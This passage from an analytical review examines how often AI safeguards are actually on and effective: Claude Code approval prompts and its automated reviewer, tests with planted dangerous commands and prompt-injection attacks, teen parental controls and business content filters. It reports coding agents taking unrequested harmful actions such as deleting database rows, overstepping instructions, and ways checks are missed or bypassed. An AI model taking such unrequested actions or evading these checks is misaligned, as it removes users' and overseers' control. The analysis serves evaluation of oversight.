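Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports five figures, which count different things.

| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts |
| 39% rejected | Plans that the agent presented for approval |
| 25% started with prompts bypassed | Interactive sessions |
| 62% had bypassed prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands | Users |
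| 49.5% had written a standing permission for shell commands | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 |

The 25% figure is the closest to an off-rate. Prompts were on at the start of at most 75% of sessions, because some sessions outside the 25% used an automated check instead. The 62% figure combines two very different behaviors and counts anyone who had ever done either, so someone who once silenced prompts for a harmless test command counts the same as someone who bypasses every prompt every day.

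Most of the standing permissions seem to have been very broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote a broad one. If they are shares of the 49.5% of users with a standing permission, about half of them did, which is 24% of all active users. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

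Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from the company's own staff.

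The approval rate has also risen from the 93% given in Anthropic's earlier post on how it built the automated check, so the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The set of prompts also changed, because more users granted standing permissions and some moved to the automated check.

Users rejected plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they read the plans. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it. The menu Anthropic documents includes an option to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. We therefore can't infer that users would reject close to 39% of commands if they read them as carefully as they read plans.

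### The planted dangerous commands

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, researchers have to know that one appeared. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

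The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 5% of the 116 commands the check missed, so the commands that were hard for the check were apparently even harder for people. Adding an approval prompt that people click through out of habit would therefore improve very little on an automated check.

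Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear down attention, as nuisance alerts do in cars. But even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command.

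The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Someone who approves everything without reading will get through 50 prompts sooner than a careful reader, so careless testers could be overrepresented late in the sessions. Randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt for each tester would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so or how many testers were in each group.

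With 1,053 testers, the margin of error around 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have seen that the command was dangerous but assumed it could do no harm there. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more of these commands. But real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the planted ones, so they would be harder to catch.

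Anthropic was also measuring a product it sells. It designed the study and published the results in the post announcing that the automated check would become the default. The same post reported that business customers using the check submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic has not published the commands, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were unusually easy for the check. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the announcement in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was convinced that constant confirmation does not work, but noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands.

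These weaknesses could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to reverse it. To do as well as the check, people in real work would have to refuse at more than six times the rate they did in the study.

Little independent evidence is available to compare with Anthropic's main result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either approval of each action or automated review. Participants mostly wrote rules that had the agent ask them later, and they then explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions. The summary does not compare approval of each action with automated review, so it neither confirms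 nor contradicts that result.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

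These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious harm occurs in ten of 10,000 manual sessions and ten of 10,000 automated ones. If the systems flag 160 of the manual sessions and 400 of the automated ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the check has prevented no serious harm. This could happen if the systems flag a session whenever the check blocks an attempt. Anthropic has not published the numbers of sessions or the rate of harm across all of them.

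The users also chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the same company's site, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching away from the automated check for work on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake can cause serious harm. The bias could also run in the other direction, because the agent works nine times longer between interruptions when the check is on, which gives it more opportunity to do damage in each session.

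Users in manual approval mode also did not necessarily see every command, because standing permissions still applied. Anthropic does not report whether a prompt appeared before each harmful action. The 6.3% therefore describes manual mode as people had set it up, like the effect measured among equipped cars. It does not measure how well people do when they read every prompt.

### How approval changes with experience

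Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

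Both trends may partly reflect which people became experienced users. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether their behavior changed with experience.

More interruptions also do not show that users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user who is watching for progress may not notice a brief command that uploads a file until it is too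 late to stop it.

### What developers say about their own habits

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not reliably more careful with its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code closely, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. The share who often approved actions this way was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers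 allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who hear of more incidents may also work in places where agents do more.

The sample is not representative. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because they judged the others too fast to be genuine. But the result makes it doubtful that warning developers about dangerous commands would be enough to make them read prompts.

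In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An agent that offers to remember approvals could therefore keep applying one that the user gave without paying attention.

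*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt may name a program without showing what it will do to the user's files, so even an attentive user can't judge whether to approve it. These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

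### Counts from shared settings files

Some developers publish their agent's settings along with their code, so outsiders can count standing permissions. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed the agent to run any Python program, 22.2% allowed it to delete files and 2.6% allowed it to open a shell that can run any command. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything.

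*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public projects with agent configurations and found broad permissions to run programs in 2.5% of them. The share was 12.6% among the 533 projects that had settings or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points).

| Source | Share with a very broad permission | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 48% or 24%, depending on the reading | Active command-line users |
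| UpGuard, January 2026 | 14.5% for any Python program | Published personal settings files |
| Kapner and colleagues, September 2026 | 2.5% | Public projects with agent configurations |
| Kapner and colleagues, September 2026 | 12.6% | Those with settings or hooks |

Much of the difference probably arises because one figure is a share of users and the other is a share of files. A developer who has ten projects and grants a broad permission in one of them counts fully towards the share of users, but only one of their ten files counts towards the share of files. UpGuard's files are also unusual, because developers normally keep personal settings out of shared code, and those who publish them may be less careful. Kapner and colleagues studied what projects share, so they may have missed permissions that developers keep on their own computers.

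UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), reports a share of files as a share of developers. One developer can have many files, so the data do not support the headline.

Counting risky permissions also requires knowing how the agent interprets them. UpGuard's most common permission of concern, found in 29.0% of files, was for a file-search utility that can also run other programs. Kapner and colleagues counted the same permission as dangerous until they found in Claude Code's documentation that it does not automatically approve using the utility to run other programs. Both of their checking programs contained the error, and correcting it removed 62 findings. UpGuard's 29.0% may therefore overstate the danger, although its files date from months before that documentation check, when the agent may have handled the permission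 differently.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI has published less about its users. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users in internal traffic had allowed all commands beginning with "python", but gave no percentage. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of prompts that Codex customers approve or the share of sessions in which they remove all restrictions. Cursor, another coding tool, announced an automated check in *Auto-review Run Mode*. Its documentation, *Run Modes*, warns that the check can wrongly allow or block actions. Neither page gives usage figures, and comparable figures for GitHub Copilot are hard to find.

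Even if every company published its approval rate, ranking products by that rate would mislead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan, of each file change, or only of actions that would leave a sandbox (a restricted area where the agent can work freely). A product that asks only about unusual actions would probably have a lower approval rate than one that asks about everything, even if its users are no more careful.

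### Replacing most prompts with an automated check

Anthropic introduced its automated check, auto mode, in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the default on every plan when Claude Code is used in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with exceptions that include organisations with a configuration for American health-privacy rules. Users can still choose manual approval or bypass the checks.

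When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, but ignores any broad enough to allow arbitrary programs. It then lets through most actions that only read information or edit files in the project. A second model reviews nearly everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

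Anthropic describes the original reviewer as working in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower review of the flagged actions cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the slower review also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In the missed cases, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

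Some of those 52 cases were in the test because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch commands that the reviewer would allow. Anthropic said the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The later experiment does not contradict this, because it compared the check with people who mostly did not notice the danger. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

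The outside testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each model, according to Anthropic's August announcement. None succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, and only 0.09% (about two of 2,160) succeeded with all checks bypassed. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the check, the test shows almost nothing about how much the check adds. OpenAI's automated reviewer had a clearer effect in the same test, cutting the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's model from 19.03% to 5.83%.

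The safety company Apollo Research tested the check with artificial attacks inside real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had already seen, so the rate for unfamiliar attacks alone may be higher. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like a normal part of a project.

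### What to measure about the new default

Prompts were built into every copy of Claude Code, but they would have stopped few dangerous commands. Suppose that such commands were spread evenly across sessions, that 75% of sessions had prompts on throughout, that no standing permissions applied, and that users did as well as the paid testers. They would then have stopped

0.75 × 0.136 = 10%.

The 89% for the automated check needs the same adjustments. Anthropic does not appear to have published how much work is now done with the check on. The share of sessions that start with it on would overstate its use if users often switch to bypassing the checks a few minutes later. The share of actions taken with it on would be more useful, because one overnight session can contain more commands than dozens of short ones. Anthropic would also need to report how many dangerous actions never reach the automated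 check because a user's rule or a built-in exemption lets them through.

The number of blocked actions does not measure how well the check works. In Vorwerck's post, Gusto reports that roughly 10% of its sessions included a block, and the post treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session with 25 reviewed actions, none of them dangerous, has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Independent reviewers would have to examine samples of both blocked and allowed actions to estimate how often the check is right.

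Anthropic could use the gradual introduction of the new default to test whether it reduces harm. Pro, Max and Team accounts changed on 14 August, while Enterprise accounts initially kept the old default. Anthropic could randomly sample all sessions, not just flagged ones, and compare how serious harm per 1,000 sessions changed in the two groups. This would avoid much of the bias in the earlier comparison. It would also count users who turned the check off, so it would measure the effect of the default as people actually use it.

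A separate test should measure how carefully people read the remaining prompts. People who see one prompt a day might read it more carefully than people who see 50, or they might read it less carefully because they assume the automated check has already dealt with anything serious. No company appears to have published data on which happens.

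## Parental controls and content filters in AI products

A parent sets parental controls for a teenager, and a business that builds an app often sets content filters for its customers, whereas a developer who switches off approval prompts mostly puts their own files at risk. Companies have published little about how often these controls and filters are on. The most revealing figures are about Instagram and came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that American states had filed against its owner, Meta, in 2023.

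### Automatic protections and controls that parents set up

Some protections for teenagers start automatically when a company believes a user is under 18, while others work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. ChatGPT has both kinds. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) promises stronger safeguards around violence, self-harm and romantic roleplay whenever its system estimates that a user is under 18. A parent who wants safety alerts has to link accounts with the teenager. Either of them can send the invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, but the other has to accept it. Either can also unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent is notified, but the alerts stop and the parent can no longer manage the settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

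Of the 11 settings that OpenAI lists for linked accounts, the only protection that starts on is a safeguard that reduces sensitive content. Study mode, study hours and quiet hours (times when the teenager can't use ChatGPT) all start off. The other seven settings generally start on, but they let the teenager use a feature, such as image generation, or let OpenAI use the teenager's data. If ChatGPT already treats the user as a teenager, a parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gains the alerts and little else. The number of linked accounts would therefore show how many parents could receive an alert, but not how many had set quiet hours.

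### How many families use parental controls

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of linked accounts, though its July post reports 18 million weekly users of interactive maths and science features. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked accounts among the things OpenAI had not disclosed. They also wrote that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them, but gave no figure.

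In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. That figure is nearly three years old, and it is hard to find a newer one or comparable figures for Character.AI and Google's Gemini chatbot.

In October 2025, Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) announced parental controls for teenagers' use of AI that the company was still building. By April 2026, parents could see the topics their teenager had discussed with Meta's AI assistant over the past week, but only if they had set up supervision, Meta's name for its parental controls. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of supervised American teenagers had more than doubled in a year. It doesn't give the number, so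 the share of teenagers supervised could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. A month later, Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) cited the doubling as a sign that the tools are useful, again without giving the number. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could not recall Meta ever disclosing the share of teen accounts with parental controls on, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

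### Instagram's 90% and 1.8%

In December 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder that suggests closing the app after a set time. Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document the states produced in court showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed that figure.

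Most teenagers who try a safety feature may keep it on even though few teenagers use it overall. If 2,000 out of 100,000 teenagers turn on a reminder and 1,800 keep it on, 90% of those who tried it still use it, but they are only 1.8% of all the teenagers. The few who chose the reminder probably found it tolerable, but the 90% doesn't measure whether the rest wanted it or knew about it.

The witnesses disagreed about why so few teenagers used such tools. "Most teens didn't want it," Mosseri said of Take a Break, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, blamed the design of Quiet Mode, which silences notifications and which 8.7% used. It was off by default and hard to find. Volichenko's team had asked to turn a feature on automatically for younger teenagers, but leadership refused because of the effect on Instagram use. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid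 safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, identifies the feature as Take a Break, while eNCA identifies it as Quiet Mode. In both accounts, Meta's staff expected the default to matter a great deal.

Meta made Take a Break the default on teen accounts in late 2024, and Mosseri told the court that the low initial use was now "entirely moot". The share of teen accounts with the feature on must have risen greatly. But the reminder only suggests a break, so its value depends on how often teenagers then put the phone down, which Meta does not appear to have published. Mosseri said the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

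### Who counts as a teenager

Meta's teen accounts limit who can contact a teenager and what content the teenager sees. Meta's *Hundreds of Millions of Teens Are Now in Teen Accounts* (2025) gives the number of teens in these accounts. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in the United States have kept the default restrictions.

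The 97% covers only teenagers Meta has identified as teenagers. Suppose 1,000 people aged 13 to 15 use Instagram, and 300 of them have registered as adults without Meta detecting it. If 97% of the other 700 keep the restrictions, 679 are protected, or 68% of the whole group. With 100 undetected accounts instead of 300, the share would be 87%. Meta acknowledges that some teenagers claim to be adults, and it uses AI to find them and move them into teen accounts. In a later statement about its agreement with the states, Meta said it was strengthening this technology. It does not appear to have published an estimate of how many teenagers it misses.

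The 97% figure also does not show that teenagers like the restrictions, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. Teenagers who asked and were refused count as having stayed, as do those who never asked. So would a teenager who opened a second account with a false age, if the first account still existed.

In October 2025 Meta introduced a setting for the content teenagers see, inspired by the ratings for films suitable from age 13. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teenagers had remained in it. Some of the others may have moved to the stricter setting Meta offers parents, so the share with looser protection could be well below 10%.

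| Figure | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% kept Take a Break on | Teenagers in early tests who had turned it on | eNCA |
| 1.8% used Take a Break | Teenagers on Instagram, before it became the default | Michigan Public |
| 97% stayed in the default restrictions | Americans aged 13 to 15 in Instagram teen accounts | Meta |
| Nine in ten stayed in the 13+ content setting | Teenagers whom Instagram placed in it | Meta |
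| Supervision more than doubled in a year | American teenagers, with no starting number | Meta |

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a proposed settlement that would replace some of these reminders with limits that Instagram and Facebook enforce. Users under 18 would have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. Protection would depend less on whether teenagers heed a message and more on how many parents lift the limits and how many teenagers pass as adults. An independent auditor would have wide access to Meta's information, which should include both numbers. The settlement would also prohibit misleading statements about safety features. The states had argued in court that the 90% claim misled parents.

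### Whether the protections work when they are on

The most detailed recent test of a chatbot's teenage protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families. It tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. The tests used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Comparing the two rounds separates the effect of the launch from long-standing faults better than a single test would, although OpenAI could have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks.

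Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI estimates age partly from when and how people use an account, so its estimates might be more accurate for real teenagers than for testers, though a stated age of 13 should be among the easiest signs to detect.

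Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Parents could not have noticed this failure. It is unlikely to be bad luck, because if each conversation had a one in five chance of triggering an alert, none of 13 accounts would have triggered one only about 5% of the time. Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that they depend on an account's history. If so, they may work better for long-standing users than the tests on new accounts suggest, but a teenager who opens an account during a crisis would be poorly protected.

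OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI's help page says trained reviewers assess serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before the company sends an alert, and that alerts may not be available for a few hours after accounts are linked. That delay could explain missing alerts only on the first day. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many conversations its reviewers examined, how many led to an alert and how long the alerts took.

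Even reliable alerts would reach few parents if few had linked their accounts. Hypothetically, if 10% of teenage users had linked accounts and alerts were sent in half of the serious cases on those accounts, parents would learn of 5% of all serious cases, while the chatbot's own response matters in every case.

Companies often reply that a test is out of date. In late 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teen accounts, with any available protections turned on, and found that the chatbots missed warning signs of several mental health conditions. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the test predated important updates. That may well be true, but it would also mean that nobody outside the company had tested the version then in use. In a separate assessment of Grok, Common Sense Media found unacceptable risks in every mode it tested, including Kids Mode. A parent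 who turned on Kids Mode would increase the share of users with the feature on without making the chatbot safe by that standard.

A control can also work as designed and still leave children other ways to use AI. Common Sense Media (2026) points out that parents and schools can turn off Google's Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Google Search. Experts quoted by Consumer Reports say teenagers can get around ChatGPT's parental controls by opening another account or using ChatGPT without logging in. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that when parents have scheduled study mode, teenagers can leave it by deleting "@study" from the message box.

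### Counting tools that work

According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar tested Instagram's advertised safety tools with teen accounts in March 2025, and academics from New York University and Northeastern University checked the results that summer. Fairplay's *Instagram teen accounts fail to protect children* (2025) reports that 64% of the tools were ineffective and 17% worked as Meta described. TribLive reports that there were 47 tools, so about 30 were ineffective and eight worked as described. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts.

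In a wider audit, 51 of 86 advertised tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube failed. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* explains that the auditors checked whether each tool worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, so a working tool buried deep in a menu counted as a failure. That is a sensible test of whether children are protected, but it means that fewer than 51 tools may have been broken. Both studies also gave every tool equal weight, so a faulty break reminder counted as much as a faulty barrier between children and adult strangers. The auditors found the second kind of fault on Snapchat, where adults could find and message teenagers without restriction.

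Meta's own evidence is more favourable. It asked the safety company Alice to test the content settings, and Alice confirmed that teen accounts start in the 13+ setting and that teenagers can't choose the loosest one without a parent's permission. Instagram accounts in the default setting saw 68% less mature content than teen accounts on a competitor, though this doesn't show whether either app was good enough. Alice's results don't directly contradict Béjar's, since Alice tested one group of settings more than a year later.

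### Content filters that businesses can change

Businesses often build chatbots on a model that another company developed, so several parties can affect what the chatbot blocks. The model's developer trains it to refuse some requests. The developer, or a cloud company that rents out access to the model, may also run a filter that examines each message and reply. The business that makes the app can often tighten or loosen this filter, or add its own. The app may also give its users a switch, but they usually cannot see what the other parties chose.

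In 2025 Microsoft and Google both offered every customer adjustable content filters for AI models, but their defaults differed. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models filtered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of at least medium severity by default, and businesses needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. Google's adjustable filters covered similar categories but were off by default for its newer Gemini models, so a business that never changed the settings did not get them. Google still kept some protections that developers could not remove, including checks for content that endangers children.

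Public information covers the availability and default settings of these filters, but no major model developer or cloud company appears to have published the share of customers who loosen or turn them off. OpenAI says it has also released policies and tools that other developers can build into their own systems, but it does not say in its July post how many have done so.

The share of business customers that keep a filter on would also be a poor measure of how many people it protects. Suppose 95 of 100 businesses keep the default filter, but the five that turn it off run popular apps that handle 60% of all messages. The filter then applies to only 40% of messages.

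Switching off a filter does not always leave users unprotected. A company that helps moderators review violent posts may need the model to process them, and a children's app may replace the standard filter with a stricter one. Microsoft also let businesses set some filters to label harmful content without blocking it. Such a filter is on, but it protects users only if the app acts on the label.

### Models that anyone can download

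Some developers publish a model's files so that anyone can run it on their own computers. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and release a separate filter to run alongside it, as Meta did with Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. But they can't see whether people who download the model run the filter. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less.

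The publisher can still count downloads, but these don't measure how many people use the model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, counts requests for certain files as downloads. A company might download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated testing system might download the same model 1,000 times without serving anyone.

Comparing a model's downloads with its filter's downloads doesn't show how many copies run with a filter. If people downloaded the model a million times and the filter 100,000 times, the share of copies running with a filter could still be almost anything. Some people download a filter only to study it or to use it with a different model, and others run the model with another company's filter.

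Outsiders can learn a little about whether a downloaded model's filter is in use by sending test prompts to public apps that run the model. If an app answers a request that the filter normally blocks, the filter is probably missing, loosened or ignored. If the app refuses, the filter may have blocked the request, or the model may have refused because of its training. These tests don't cover copies that people run privately.

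## What a deployment count can support, and what to measure instead

Companies often describe a safeguard's reach by the number of people who have it. Meta, for example, announced that hundreds of millions of teenagers were in its teen accounts. It is a short step from such a count to a claim like "this safeguard protects a million users". That claim depends on a chain of reasoning:

1. A million users have the safeguard.
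2. Users who have it keep it switched on.
3. If it is on, it operates when danger comes.
4. If it operates, people heed it.
5. The benefit found in testing therefore reaches all million users.

### Where the reasoning fails

A deployment count can be too high, or it can leave out people who need the protection. In 2023, 41% of registered American vehicles came from a model series that offered lane departure warning, but only an estimated 28% had it. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13. A count of teenage accounts would leave out any real 13-year-olds the system missed in the same way.

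Many people switch off the safeguards they have. In the General Motors cars that Flannagan and colleagues followed, lane departure warning was on for about half of driving time. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts bypassed.

A safeguard that is on may still fail when it is needed. MdynamiX found lane-keeping especially unsatisfactory on country roads and in bad weather, where MdynamiX expected the greatest safety gains. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a similar problem with ChatGPT's alerts to parents, although OpenAI disputes the findings.

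People also ignore safeguards that are working. Drivers in the General Motors cars did not brake within three seconds after 19% of urgent alerts about a slowing vehicle, and Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

Finally, a benefit found in testing may not carry over to ordinary use. Sound warnings made drivers slow down in a Leeds simulator, but the drivers could not switch them off. Anthropic's automated check missed 7% of artificial attacks, but the company warns that this is not the miss rate in real use. Real dangers could be easier or harder to detect.

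Even if every step held, "protects a million users" would be vague, because most of those users would never have encountered the danger. The number of harms prevented would be more informative. An inflated claim may also cause harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence, and a parent who relies on alerts may ask fewer questions. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

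### What counts are good for

Deployment counts are easier to collect than data on use. Manufacturers' production records covered 7.1 million American cars from a single model year, whereas IIHS needed observers at ten dealerships over three months to read the settings of 2,384 cars. Deployment counts are also easier to check, because anyone can buy a product and see whether it has a feature, but usually only the maker knows how many customers leave the feature on.

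A count also sets an upper limit on use, which is sometimes all a reader needs. Snap's chief executive said that about 2% of American teenagers on Snapchat had linked their accounts to a parent's, so the linked controls could not have been helping most families, however the 2% used them.

If users cannot switch a feature off, the deployment count also shows how many have it on. This is true of the crash recorders that European law requires, and of automatic emergency braking in the American cars whose makers have removed the off switch. It is less clear for software, where users may have an easy way around a safeguard. Anthropic says its automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service, but the user can leave the mode in which the check runs or type the command themselves.

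The best argument for deployment counts is that they can produce a correct estimate of harm prevented without data on how often the feature is on. This requires multiplying the count by an effect measured among everyone who has the feature, which already includes people who switched it off. The earlier estimate that lane departure warning prevents about 3% of relevant American crashes uses this method.

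The same method would work for AI. Suppose a company gives an automated check to 100,000 randomly chosen accounts and delays it for another 100,000. Over a year, 410 accounts in the first group have a serious incident, compared with 500 in the second. The check has prevented about 90 incidents per 100,000 accounts, so giving it to a million similar accounts should prevent about 900 a year, with a margin of error of about 600. The company can make this estimate without knowing who switched the check off.

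The estimate holds only for the same version of the check, the same default and similar users. If the company later turns the check on for everyone who had not chosen a setting, it has to measure the effect again. No AI company appears to have published such an effect for approval prompts, parental controls or content filters, so there is no suitable figure to multiply their deployment counts by. Knowing what share of users have the check on would also help explain a disappointing result, since a check that few people use needs a different fix from one that misses most dangers.

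### How far the evidence from cars applies to AI

Some of the reasons drivers lose a feature's protection also apply to AI. A lane departure warning can go off about eleven times a day, and Anthropic says approval prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. In both cases, nearly all the events are harmless. Responses also seem to weaken with repetition. Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted commands late in a session than early on, and lane changes without a signal became more common as the General Motors cars covered more miles. Defaults also matter in both fields. Few Mazda owners switched on a speed warning that appears to have come switched off, and few teenagers used Instagram's break reminder before Meta made it the default.

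These similarities can help predict the direction of an effect, but not its size. A company that doubles the number of prompts should expect users to read each one less carefully. An on-rate of 87% for lane systems is no basis for estimating how many people keep a content filter on.

There are also four important differences.

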